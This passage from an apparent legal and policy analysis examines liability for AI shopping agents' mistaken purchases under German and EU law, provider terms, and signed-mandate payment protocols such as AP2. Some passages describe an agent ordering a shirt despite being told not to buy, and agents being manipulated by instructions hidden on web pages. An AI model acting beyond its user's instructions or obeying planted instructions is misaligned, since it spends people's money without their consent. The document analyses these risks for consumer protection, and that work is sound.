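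The sums are often small. If the agent orders shoes in the wrong size and the buyer returns them in time, the buyer loses the postage, perhaps €6. A wrong hotel booking costs more. Suppose the agent books the non-refundable €140 room for June instead of July, and the same room in July now costs €160. The buyer spends €300 instead of €140 for one usable night, so the mistake costs them €160.

### Breach of contract

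Section 280 BGB lets a person claim damages if the other party to a contract breaches a duty and causes a loss. The buyer has to prove the duty, the breach and the loss. The law then presumes fault, so the provider has to show that it wasn't negligent.

What the provider owes the buyer depends on what it agreed to do. Someone who accepts Google's or Amazon's terms usually has a contract with that company, even if they pay nothing for the agent. If a chatbot only suggests shoes, the provider probably hasn't promised that they will suit the buyer. But Google has said that its planned agent will buy only if the purchase meets every condition the buyer has set, and a court could easily treat keeping to those conditions as Google's main obligation. Ordering two pairs would then be a breach if the buyer had allowed one. A buyer who asked for "good running shoes for about €120" would find it hard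 to name a condition that the agent broke.

Negligence is harder to judge, because no employee of the provider picked the wrong shoe. The buyer's best argument is that the provider should have programmed the agent to check the size, quantity and total price on the order form against the buyer's limits before paying. This check is simple to program, so a provider that omits it will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The provider has a better defence if the agent bought from a professional fake shop that also deceived careful people. Hacker's analogy with section 278 would weaken that defence, because the provider would be responsible for the agent's failure much as it is for an employee's. However, the analogy is a scholar's proposal and not settled law.

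The buyer also needs evidence, and the provider holds most of it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. That copy should include their instructions to the agent and the resulting orders, but it may not show why the agent chose size 43.

Even a buyer who proves all this may not recover the full amount. Under section 254 BGB, a court reduces damages if the injured person contributed to the loss or failed to limit it. A buyer who lets the 14-day withdrawal period pass can hardly expect the provider to reimburse €119 for shoes they could have returned. Manual confirmation prevents many wrong purchases, but a buyer who approves an order with "size 43" on the screen is partly responsible for the mistake, which reduces or eliminates their claim against the provider.

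Amazon's Auto-Buy is a special case when Amazon itself sells the product, because the shop and the provider then belong to the same group and the customer's instruction is already in Amazon's systems. If the customer asked Amazon's assistant for one pair and it ordered two, Amazon could hardly argue that it believed the customer wanted two. The customer might therefore not owe the price at all, in which case they wouldn't need damages.

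### When the agent counts as a defective product

Sections 327 and following of the BGB, in force since 2022, cover digital products, including apps and online services. They implement an EU directive that deliberately avoids technology-specific rules, so an AI agent falls under the same standards as a photo app.

The rules also apply when the consumer provides personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to comply with the law. If the provider of a free shopping agent also uses shopping requests for advertising, its users have the same basic rights as paying subscribers.

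A digital product must do what the contract promises. Under section 327e, it must also have the quality that is usual for products of its kind and that consumers can expect. Advertising helps determine what they can expect, so marketing claims such as Amazon's statement that Buy for Me handles the entire purchase have legal weight.

Providers can reply that all current agents make mistakes and that consumers know this. A court might accept that argument if the agent misjudged a customer review, but it is less persuasive if the agent ignored a number the buyer had typed in. A provider also cannot lower the standard just by stating in its terms that the agent may make errors. Section 327h requires the provider to tell the consumer, before the contract, exactly how the product falls short, and to obtain their separate and express agreement.

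The remedies are poorly suited to a wrong purchase. The buyer can demand a repair, end the contract with the provider or reduce the price. For a subscription at €20 a month, a price reduction returns a few euros at most, and for a free agent it returns nothing. Only damages can cover the €160 from the hotel booking, and section 327i refers damages claims back to section 280, which requires fault. The main benefit of the digital product rules is that they define a breach by what consumers can expect, regardless of how the provider describes the service.

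### What the providers' terms say about the risk

The large providers' general US terms place most of the risk on the user. In its 2025 terms, Amazon excluded liability for any damages from the use of its services, as far as the law allows, and made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Google limited its total liability to $200 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was higher, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI used a similar formula with a minimum of $100. A free ChatGPT user who lost $140 on a hotel room could therefore recover no more than $100, and only after establishing that OpenAI was liable.

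These are general terms, and a feature that buys on its own may have separate conditions. Companies often revise their terms, so the current version is worth reading before turning on such a feature. Universal Cart leaves returns and refunds to the merchant, which works well if the merchant sent the wrong item but helps less if it sent what the agent ordered.

Clauses like these would mostly fail in a German consumer contract:

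- A company can't exclude liability for intentional harm in advance (section 276 BGB).
- Its standard terms can't exclude or limit liability for gross negligence (section 309 no. 7).
- For ordinary negligence, the courts don't let it exclude liability for duties that are essential to the contract. It may only limit the damages to the foreseeable loss that is typical of such a contract.

If an agent buys on conditions, keeping to those conditions is surely an essential duty. The typical foreseeable loss is the cost of an unwanted purchase, so the permitted limit would reduce the buyer's claim very little. If a clause goes too far, the court strikes it out and applies the statutory rules rather than trimming it to what would have been lawful (section 306). A provider that copied a $100 cap into its German terms could therefore end up with no cap. Amazon's German conditions of use followed the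 permitted pattern in 2025, with unlimited liability for intent and gross negligence and limited liability for ordinary breaches of essential duties.

Section 327s BGB stops companies from contracting out of the digital product rules, but it makes an exception for damages. Damages are the one remedy that matters here, so the buyer's main protection is the general limits on standard terms.

In the United States, the buyer has fewer fixed rules to rely on. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects claims based on agency law, product liability and negligence. The firm notes that providers and the businesses using their agents can divide the risk by contract, but that the contract doesn't bind consumers. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that build, adapt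 or use AI from defending themselves by blaming the software. A buyer there still has to find a legal basis for the claim and get past the provider's terms.

### Why the new product liability rules don't cover an unwanted order

The EU's new Product Liability Directive seems at first to be the obvious way to recover the loss. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

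The directive, however, covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If an agent with access to online storage deletes a family's photos, the family may have a claim. If it spends €140 on the wrong hotel night, the buyer loses money, but the agent hasn't damaged any property or data. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and the directive's recitals exclude it as a ground for liability.

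Germany can't use its own product liability law to fill the gap, because the directive doesn't let member states go further on the matters it covers. The federal cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the Product Liability Act of 1989, but the 1989 Act is also limited to death, injury and damage to property, so it makes no difference to an unwanted order which version applies. General tort law offers little more, because Section 823(1) BGB protects health, property and similar rights, but not a person's wealth as such.

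The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims outside contract. Its withdrawal has a limited effect on shoppers because it would not have created a new right to compensation for a bad purchase.

### Proposals to assign the risk by law

In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Busch (2026) finds that EU consumer law gives little guidance on how the consumer, provider and trader should share the loss. His examples are an agent that buys the wrong product, exceeds a spending limit because of a malfunction, or follows malicious instructions hidden on a page. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others gave support or input to CERRE's series, though the paper states only Busch's own views.

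Busch is also a lead author on the most developed draft, the European Law Institute's model rules. The rules treat the consumer's contract with the supplier of the assistant separately from the contract with the shop, as the institute explained at its webinar. Under Article 6, the supplier must let the consumer confirm a purchase beforehand or object to it, unless the consumer opts out. Article 15 requires suppliers to warn users when they learn of problematic trading partners. If a supplier knew of complaints about a fake shop and let the agent buy there anyway, this duty would give the buyer a much clearer claim than section 280 does today.

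The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* limits when an unexpected order binds the consumer and also covers the liability of the assistant's supplier to third parties. A shop left with returned or unpaid shoes would be an obvious claimant. The supplier could then have to pay for its software's error even if the buyer never sued it.

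There is a good economic argument for that result. A provider can see the same mistake across thousands of orders and fix it once, while an individual buyer or shop sees only its own case. The provider can also spread the cost over all its users. The argument is weaker where the provider can't tell a mistake from a change of mind. If buyers could make the provider pay for every disappointing purchase, they would have less reason to give careful instructions, and providers would probably raise fees or ask for confirmation every time. A sensible rule would make the provider pay when the agent breaks a recorded limit, and leave the buyer to bear the loss when the purchase is only a matter of taste.

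#### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission instead proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. Even with quick negotiations, buyers are unlikely to benefit before 2028.

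Article 26 deals with software that can conclude contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that it covers a retailer's own assistant as well as an independent agent that buys from many shops. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that, on the law firm Bristows' reading, it may also reach simpler tools that follow fixed rules. When consumers first use such a system, they would have to choose one of three settings:

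1. They confirm every contract.
2. They confirm only certain contracts, for example those above a maximum price.
3. They confirm nothing, and the agent buys by itself.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show key information, including the price and the trader's identity. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, it would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the setting. The article does not cover financial services.

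These duties concern permission and information, and they only indirectly affect whether the buyer can recover a loss. If a buyer asks to confirm anything above €120 and the agent orders two pairs for €238 without asking, the provider would probably have breached Article 26. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that a breach of the new duties automatically counts as an unfair practice and triggers the remedies for one. German unfair competition law already gives consumers damages in some such cases. The Commission could also impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases, although that money wouldn't go to the buyer. An order for size 43 at €119 would be below the buyer's limit, so the buyer would again have to rely on section 280.

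Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. Article 26 is open to that criticism because many people will pick a setting once, in a hurry, and it will then apply to their purchases for months. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the academics Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when agents are involved.

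#### What consumer advocates and politicians want

In August 2026 Theresa Schopper, the Green minister responsible for consumer protection in Baden-Württemberg, called for binding rules, preferably at EU level, before AI agents come into mass use. She wants humans to remain in charge, according to a dpa report in Pforzheimer Zeitung, *Mehr Kontrolle für KI-Agenten* (2026). Under her proposals, consumers could set spending limits, providers would label decisions made by AI, and a clear button would show when an action costs money. She also demanded that agents neither manipulate people nor be open to manipulation.

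The Commission's proposal meets some of these demands. A maximum price can serve as a condition for confirmation, and an agent that asks for confirmation must state the price. The setting without confirmation is harder to reconcile with Schopper's position, unless choosing it once is enough to keep a human in charge. Her ministry named misunderstood tasks and exceeded price limits among the dangers, but the reported demands don't include a rule on who pays when these happen.

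Consumer organisations come closer to addressing that question. In its 2026 checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, the European consumer federation BEUC calls on lawmakers to protect consumers against unexpected actions by AI, preserve their existing rights and close any legal gaps. The German federation vzbv is a member of BEUC, but the checklist doesn't commit it to a particular liability rule. BEUC doesn't specify whether the shop or the provider should bear the cost, a point on which retailers and technology companies have opposing interests.

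vzbv can also act under existing law. Since 2023, qualified consumer associations have been able to sue for redress on behalf of consumers with similar claims, provided that at least 50 people may be affected. Hardly anyone will go to court alone over €6 in postage or even a €140 hotel room. If an agent repeated the same quantity error in thousands of orders, a joint action would be realistic.

#### The view of providers and retailers

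Apple, Google, TikTok and others opposed new legislation early on, arguing in the public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act that existing EU law already deals with the harms in question (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). German contract law supports their argument to a fair degree when an agent breaks a clear limit. Their argument is weaker when the buyer's instructions were vague or the buyer's claim is hard to prove, because a buyer with a justified complaint may still get nothing.

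Providers also disagree about whom an agent acts for. Perplexity, which makes the Comet shopping agent, presents agents as tools that work for consumers, whereas Amazon wants them to deal with its platform on Amazon's terms, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* In March 2026 Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Comet. A US appeals court lifted it in August and held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems, as Legal 500 reports. The ruling concerns computer fraud law, not who pays for wrong orders. But a provider that relies on it to gain access to shops could use the same reasoning to argue that its customers made the purchases themselves.

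Retailers have a different complaint, because the right of withdrawal already makes them pay for many mistakes by other companies' agents. Rules that release the buyer from unexpected orders would add to these costs, even if the shop had processed the order correctly. The trade associations EuroCommerce and FEVAD took part in the European Law Institute's project as observers, alongside BEUC. From a shop's point of view, provider liability is fair only if the shop can also claim against the provider.

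The timing of new rules is also disputed. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, the think tank's summary of Busch's paper, acknowledges that early rules could misjudge a technology that is still changing. Busch still thinks waiting is riskier, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had become dominant. He recommends stricter rules for agents that buy on their own than for those that ask the buyer at every step.

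Standard contracts may change sooner than the law. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, a follow-up project with UNCITRAL that runs until March 2027, is meant to produce terms that companies can adopt voluntarily. A provider could use such terms to promise a refund whenever its agent exceeds a recorded limit, so buyers would no longer have to prove negligence.

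## How can a payment system show what the buyer authorised?

A promise to pay when an agent exceeds a buyer's limit helps the buyer only if the limit was recorded in a form that others can check. At present, three companies usually hold the evidence of an agent's purchase: the provider has the buyer's instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge. Google and the card networks have begun to publish standards that use digital signatures to partly close this gap. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a shop or a wallet could automatically block the order for two pairs of shoes. If the list of products were precise enough, the shop could also block size 43. Signed records help much less if the agent recorded the wrong limits or the seller is fraudulent.

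### Three records with no link between them

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes the problem in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A buyer tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the buyer disputes the charge, the retailer can show that the order came through the buyer's account, the provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

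The order goes through because of how websites usually give other software access. A buyer links the agent to a shop account once, often through a standard called OAuth, and the agent can then use an access token, a piece of data that works like a key to the account. The token can still allow a purchase weeks later, when the buyer has asked only for a search. The shop can't see that instruction because it stays with the agent's provider.

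Comparing the records afterwards is difficult. In doctoral research that followed organisations through years of data breach records, Luitel found that an organisation's history broke into incomplete pieces whenever its identifiers changed or failed to match. Agent purchases have the same weakness, because a shop may recognise the provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may use a different label for the same customer. Even a perfect match shows only that this agent bought this shirt for this person, not that the person allowed it.

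Shops also want better evidence. In a dispute over a card payment, the shop may bear the loss unless it can show proper authorisation. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, raises the question of how a shop can do so when an agent started the payment. German buyers, by contrast, need the evidence to rescind an order on the ground of error.

### Signatures, hashes and tokens

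A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a record. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key produced the signature and that the record has not changed since. The check does not show whether the contents are true, and it is only as reliable as the protection of the private key.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a record. If the shop changes the price by one cent, the hash changes. AP2 puts the order's hash into the payment record, which ties the payment to that order only.

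A payment token stands in for the card number. The wallet or card network can restrict it to one purchase, so a copied token is far less useful to a thief than a copied card number.

### What AP2's mandates contain

AP2 calls its signed records mandates. When Google launched the protocol in 2025 there were three kinds, for the buyer's intent, the cart and the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two:

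- The **checkout mandate** covers what the agent may buy. It goes to the shop.
- The **payment mandate** covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. It goes to the buyer's wallet, the shop's payment processor and, where one is involved, the card network.

UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains how an order carries the two records. It describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

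Both mandates can be open or closed. In a closed mandate, the buyer approves one finished order. An open mandate contains only limits, and the agent may later complete an order within them.

The agent drafts the mandates, but AP2 doesn't let a language model collect the buyer's consent. The buyer consents on an approval screen, which must run on conventional, predictable code. This screen might be part of a wallet app or a separate part of the provider's own app. It displays the mandate, asks the buyer to confirm it, for example with a fingerprint, and has it signed.

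Under AP2, the buyer can sign the mandate with a digital credential from an outside issuer, or the provider can sign it with its own key after the buyer has approved. The provider's signature is simpler to set up, but it makes the mandate the provider's statement about what the buyer approved. That may be good enough in a dispute between the buyer and a shop. In a dispute between the buyer and the provider, however, the key evidence would come from the provider itself, and a court would have reason to treat it with some caution.

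### Buying with and without the buyer present

If the buyer is present, a purchase runs like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the finished order.
2. The approval screen shows the order and the payment. The buyer confirms them, and the screen produces the two closed mandates.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and releases a payment token.
4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
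5. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this order.
6. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

For the buyer this is close to an ordinary online purchase, and the specification notes that a traditional checkout can often replace it.

When the agent is to buy later, the buyer approves two open mandates before leaving. These mandates contain the agent's public key, so that no other software can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the shop signs the order as before, but the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The agent sends both the open and closed mandates, and the shop and the payment companies must check the order against the buyer's limits before they go ahead. If they can't tell whether the order meets a limit, they can ask the buyer to approve it directly.

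AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. A buyer waiting for a price to fall will need one that lasts weeks or months, but even an expiry date that far away would help the shopper who sets an agent to watch the price of garden tools and then forgets about them.

### The mandates for the running shoes

The buyer in the shoe example wants one pair of black running shoes in size 42 for at most €120. AP2's standard limits list acceptable products by title and code, which will often be the shop's stock number, and have no field for size or colour. The agent therefore has to search first and turn "black, size 42" into a list of codes. Suppose it finds two suitable models at two well-known shops, and the buyer allows it to wait until 20 December for a good price.

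| Mandate | Contents | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | One pair of either Model X, black, size 42, or Model Y, black, size 42, with their codes; only from Shop 1 or Shop 2; expires 20 December | Buyer or provider |
| Open payment mandate | At most €120; only to Shop 1 or Shop 2; only from the buyer's chosen card; only for an order under the checkout mandate above; expires 20 December | Buyer or provider |
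| Closed checkout mandate | Shop 1's signed order for one pair of Model X, black, size 42, at €119 | Agent |
| Closed payment mandate | €119 to Shop 1 from the chosen card, with the hash of Shop 1's order | Agent |

**Case B, two pairs for €238,** is the easiest to stop. The shop must reject the order because the quantity is wrong. If the shop doesn't check the quantity, the wallet must still refuse the payment because €238 is above the maximum.

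The protection is weaker if the agent places two separate orders for one pair each, because each €119 order is within the limits. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt. The wallet, the card network and the payment processor may refuse the duplicate, but the specification doesn't require them to. The buyer therefore depends mainly on the provider's software to prevent a double order.

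**In Case A, size 43 for €119,** the result depends on the mandate's list of product codes. If the list contains only codes for size 42, the shop has to reject the order. But if the agent has put the code for size 43 on the list, every check succeeds. Every check also succeeds if the mandate has no product list, which AP2 allows because such limits are optional.

The buyer can catch a wrong product code on the approval screen if the screen shows it. The sample open mandate in AP2's documentation is also for a shoe. It gives the title as "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the size appears only in the product code. A screen that showed titles but not codes would hide the mistake in case A.

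**Case C, €119 to a fake shop,** depends on which shops the payment mandate allows. The checkout mandate won't stop the fraud, because the shop itself checks it and a fraudster won't reject their own order. If the payment mandate names Shop 1 and Shop 2, the wallet must refuse to pay anyone else. If the buyer let the agent buy from any shop, the fake shop can sign an order for the right shoe in the right size, and all the signatures will be valid. The shop's signature proves that it made the offer, not that it has any shoes. The maximum amount still limits the loss on that order to €120. AP2 includes such hard limits because its designers assume that attackers can manipulate the agent.

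Strict limits can also block purchases the buyer might have wanted. The maximum applies to the final payment, so €4.95 for delivery would push a €119 pair over the limit. A third model in black and size 42 at €80 would fail because its code isn't on the list. A looser mandate would avoid this but let more mistakes through. A careful buyer would probably keep the list of shops short and allow more models, since the right of withdrawal lets them return a disappointing shoe but is little help if the seller has disappeared.

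The mandates could also strengthen the buyer's legal position against the shop. The shop receives the limits on products and quantity and has to check them, so it could hardly rely on an order that exceeds them. This doesn't apply to the price limit, which is in the payment mandate, because AP2 doesn't send that mandate to the shop as such. If the signed list includes size 43, however, the record supports the shop, and the buyer would have to go to the provider and show that the original instruction was different.

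### What the other schemes prove

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly proves that an agent is genuine. Visa vets agents and gives each approved one its own signature key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its requests to the shop, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, this check confirms that the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. Visa said at the launch that the agent also indicates that it intends to look up or buy a specific product, and sends data that helps the shop recognise the customer. The protocol helps shops tell approved agents from unknown bots, but it would do little for the buyer of the shirt, because an approved agent could ignore an instruction and still pass the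 check.

Mastercard's approach is closer to AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* presents a standard, developed with Google, for a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised that consumers, shops and card issuers are meant to rely on. Mastercard plans to build it into Agent Pay, its programme for agent payments. The project's technical description, agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, describes two modes. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final values and the agent only passes them on. In autonomous mode, the user sets limits and the agent chooses the products. Mastercard also issues "agentic tokens", payment tokens that allow controls on individual transactions. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* promises shops an audit trail that may help in disputes with cardholders. For the shoe buyer, Verifiable Intent could prove much the same things as AP2, and its value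 would also depend on how good the limits were.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, 13 days after AP2. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* says it connects a chatbot directly to a shop's checkout and pays with a token from Stripe. Such a token can help show that a payment went through the intended channel, which is useful evidence against someone who steals card details. But a token alone doesn't record whether the buyer asked for size 42 or 43. Compared with AP2, the protocol focuses more on completing the checkout and less on keeping a separate signed record of what the buyer wanted.

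### What signed records can't settle

None of these standards can guarantee that an agent has understood the buyer. AP2 expressly leaves open how the agent works out what the user wants, but it does require the agent to repeat back the planned purchase before the buyer leaves, and the buyer to confirm it. This is a sensible safeguard, though it relies on people reading a screen carefully when they are trying to save effort. Mastercard itself says the decisive challenge is translating the user's intent into enforceable limits.

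Programmers can also easily make mistakes when translating a buyer's instruction into data fields. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, so €120 becomes 12000, but one example in the documentation gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that followed this example and entered 120.00 would set a limit of €1.20, though this error would only block the purchase.

Signed records also don't determine who pays when a purchase is disputed. AP2's documentation suggests that a card network could compare the signed checkout mandate with the details of a dispute, but the AP2 specification and the technical description of Verifiable Intent both exclude the rules for resolving disputes. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the mandates or how a buyer or bank can obtain them. The provider and the shop may hold the checkout mandate, while the provider, the wallet, the card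 network and the payment processor may hold the payment mandate, so someone still has to collect both. The specification says an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be very useful, but leaves it for later.

Even complete evidence that an agent exceeded the buyer's limits may not give the buyer a claim against the bank. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that, for electronic transfers from US consumer accounts, the law presumes a payment is authorised once the consumer has given an agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended.

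Mandates protect buyers only where shops and payment companies require them, because an agent may otherwise buy without one. In the shirt example, the buyer didn't want to buy anything and would not have signed a mandate. A shop that required one would have stopped the order, but a shop that accepts an old access token and a saved card would have let it through. AP2 has an error message for shops that don't support mandates, after which the purchase can continue through an ordinary checkout.

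### Five conditions for accountability

Luitel sets out five conditions that a system would have to meet before it could answer whether a particular agent acted for a particular person within the limits of a particular task:

1. A verifiable record connects the user's account, the agent at that time and the task.
2. The limits apply specifically to that task.
3. Verifiable links connect the records throughout the transaction.
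4. A system checks the limits before each action.
5. Any later change to the records is detectable.

In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Luitel explains how this could work for the shirt. The provider keeps the original request and turns it into limits that other companies' systems can enforce: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and give no other agent the power to buy. The user approves these limits before the agent starts. Each request carries a random task reference, which every company involved stores. At the checkout, the shop finds the ban on buying and blocks the order, even though the agent has access to the account. The user then receives a plain-language receipt with the result.

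Luitel credits AP2 with meeting some of these requirements, especially the limits, the check before payment and the protection against later changes. AP2 links the order to the payment well, but those links start with the mandate rather than the buyer's own words, which is what matters in case A. The buyer can show where the mistake happened if the provider has kept "size 42" with the signed list that includes size 43. If the provider has kept only the signed list, the mistake looks like the buyer's choice. AP2 also doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its authority to another agent. Luitel wants the original limit and task reference to stay with the authority each time it is passed on.

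A reference that follows a purchase through several companies also creates a privacy risk, because even a random number can link a person's activities. Luitel would therefore make the reference short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Legislation could require companies to keep such records. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), or AI AGENT Act, in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The bill is partly a competition measure. It would let users appoint an outside agent to act for them on large platforms and require the platforms to give that agent access on fair terms.

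In return, agents would have duties that no contract could remove. These include following the user's instructions and expectations, avoiding foreseeable harm, and keeping auditable records in real time (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection authority, which could remove them from the register. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop technical standards for verifying what authority a user has given an agent and how the agent used it.

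The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) shows how the duties might look in detail, though the introduced bill may differ. Agents would have to give users their records on request, except for any the user had told the agent to delete. A buyer who clears an agent's history for privacy could therefore destroy the best evidence of their instruction. The draft's access rules apply only to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, which excludes most independent shoe shops.

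The bill wouldn't close the evidence gap by itself. It requires the agent to keep records, but Luitel points out that it doesn't expressly require a verifiable chain from the user's task through the shop to the payment service. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also doesn't determine when an agent legally binds its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share a loss when an agent acts without authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. Even a complete log of that booking might not settle who should pay for it.

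The bill was before the Senate's commerce committee when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it in July. Separately, NIST has been working on the identity and permissions of agents since its draft concept paper of February 2026. It proposes to start with agents inside organisations and has put off work on those from untrusted outside sources, so its first work won't cover a shopping agent that orders from an unfamiliar shop.

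## Who bears the loss when an agent's payment is disputed?

In Germany, a bank must refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, but it doesn't have to refund an authorised payment just because the customer's agent chose badly. The bank will therefore rarely owe a refund for the shoes in the wrong size (case A) or the order from the fake shop (case C), since each cost €119 and the buyer had let the agent spend up to €120. For the two pairs bought for €238 (case B), the result depends mostly on whether the bank knew of the €120 limit or only the agent did.

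### What the buyer agrees to

Under section 675j BGB, a payment takes effect against the payer only if the payer has authorised it, meaning consented to it. The customer and the bank agree in advance how the customer gives this consent, for instance by using a card or approving a transfer in the banking app.

A buyer who authorises a payment consents to pay a sum of money to a recipient, whether or not the purchase turns out to be any good. Someone who pays €119 in a shoe shop has still authorised the payment if the shoes are too big. The same applies if an agent orders size 43 and the shoes are too big.

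The bank is also not a party to the sale, so if the buyer withdraws from the purchase, the shop owes the refund. If the bank refunds a payment but the contract with the shop is valid, the shop can demand the price again. For example, a buyer in case B who gets €238 back from the bank and keeps both pairs still owes the shop €238.

How clear the authorisation is depends on how the agent pays:

- **The buyer approves the finished order.** The payment is authorised, even if the buyer overlooked the size or the quantity on the screen.
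- **The buyer approves limits in advance, and the bank receives them.** A signed mandate could work this way. The buyer has consented only to payments within the limits, so a payment of €238 under a €120 mandate looks unauthorised.
- **The agent uses a saved card or login.** The bank doesn't receive the limit. The buyer will say they agreed to €120 at most. The bank will answer that the buyer gave the software the means to pay.

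German law has no special rule for the saved card. A court would probably reason as it would about the order itself and ask how the payment looked to the recipient of the instruction. That approach favours the bank because the recipient never saw the limit.

Mastercard describes the same gap, in which a payment may be technically authorised although the agent's action no longer reflects what the user intended. The refund rules depend on authorisation and largely ignore intention, partly because banks process payments by machine. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, points out that payment systems give the same result for the same input, and that fraud controls and legal certainty depend on this predictability. Shopping agents are less predictable, and one given the same request twice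 may buy different shoes each time.

### The refund and what the bank can claim back

If the payment was unauthorised, section 675u requires the bank to refund the full amount by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem. The bank may withhold the refund only if it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion to an authority. The customer must notify the bank without undue delay, and loses the claim 13 months after the debit at the latest.

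The bank may then have its own claim against the buyer. Section 675v makes customers pay part or all of the loss when someone misuses their card or login. A stranger using the buyer's card details to pay €238 would be an example of such misuse.

| What happened | The buyer's share |
|---|---|
| The buyer couldn't have noticed the misuse before the payment | Nothing |
| The buyer could have noticed it | Up to €50 |
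| The buyer made it possible through gross negligence | €238 |
| The buyer was grossly negligent, but the bank didn't require strong customer authentication | Nothing |
| The buyer had already reported the card as stolen | Nothing |
| The buyer took part in the fraud | €238 |

Gross negligence means ignoring something that should have been obvious to anyone. Typing a card number into a checkout is normal use of the card, and letting reputable software do it is hardly worse. But banks' terms usually forbid customers to share their online banking password or one-time codes. If a customer gives an agent the password and lets it read the codes, and an attacker then empties the account, a court could well call that grossly negligent.

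Section 675w helps the customer by requiring the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it correctly and had no technical fault. A log of the card's use does not necessarily prove that the customer agreed to the payment, and the bank needs further evidence to prove fraud or gross negligence. The BGH held in January 2016 (XI ZR 91/14) that misuse of online banking does not by itself suggest that the account holder was grossly negligent.

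An agent makes it harder for a buyer to dispute a payment honestly. "I told my agent to buy running shoes, but not two pairs" is a weaker complaint than "I know nothing about this payment", because the buyer admits giving the agent permission to pay for something.

Missing authentication also helps the customer less than it first appears, because an authorised payment remains authorised even without authentication. It prevents the bank from claiming damages after an unauthorised payment and leaves the bank with weaker evidence that the customer consented. Neither effect helps the buyer in case A, who did let the agent spend €119.

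### The three orders at the bank

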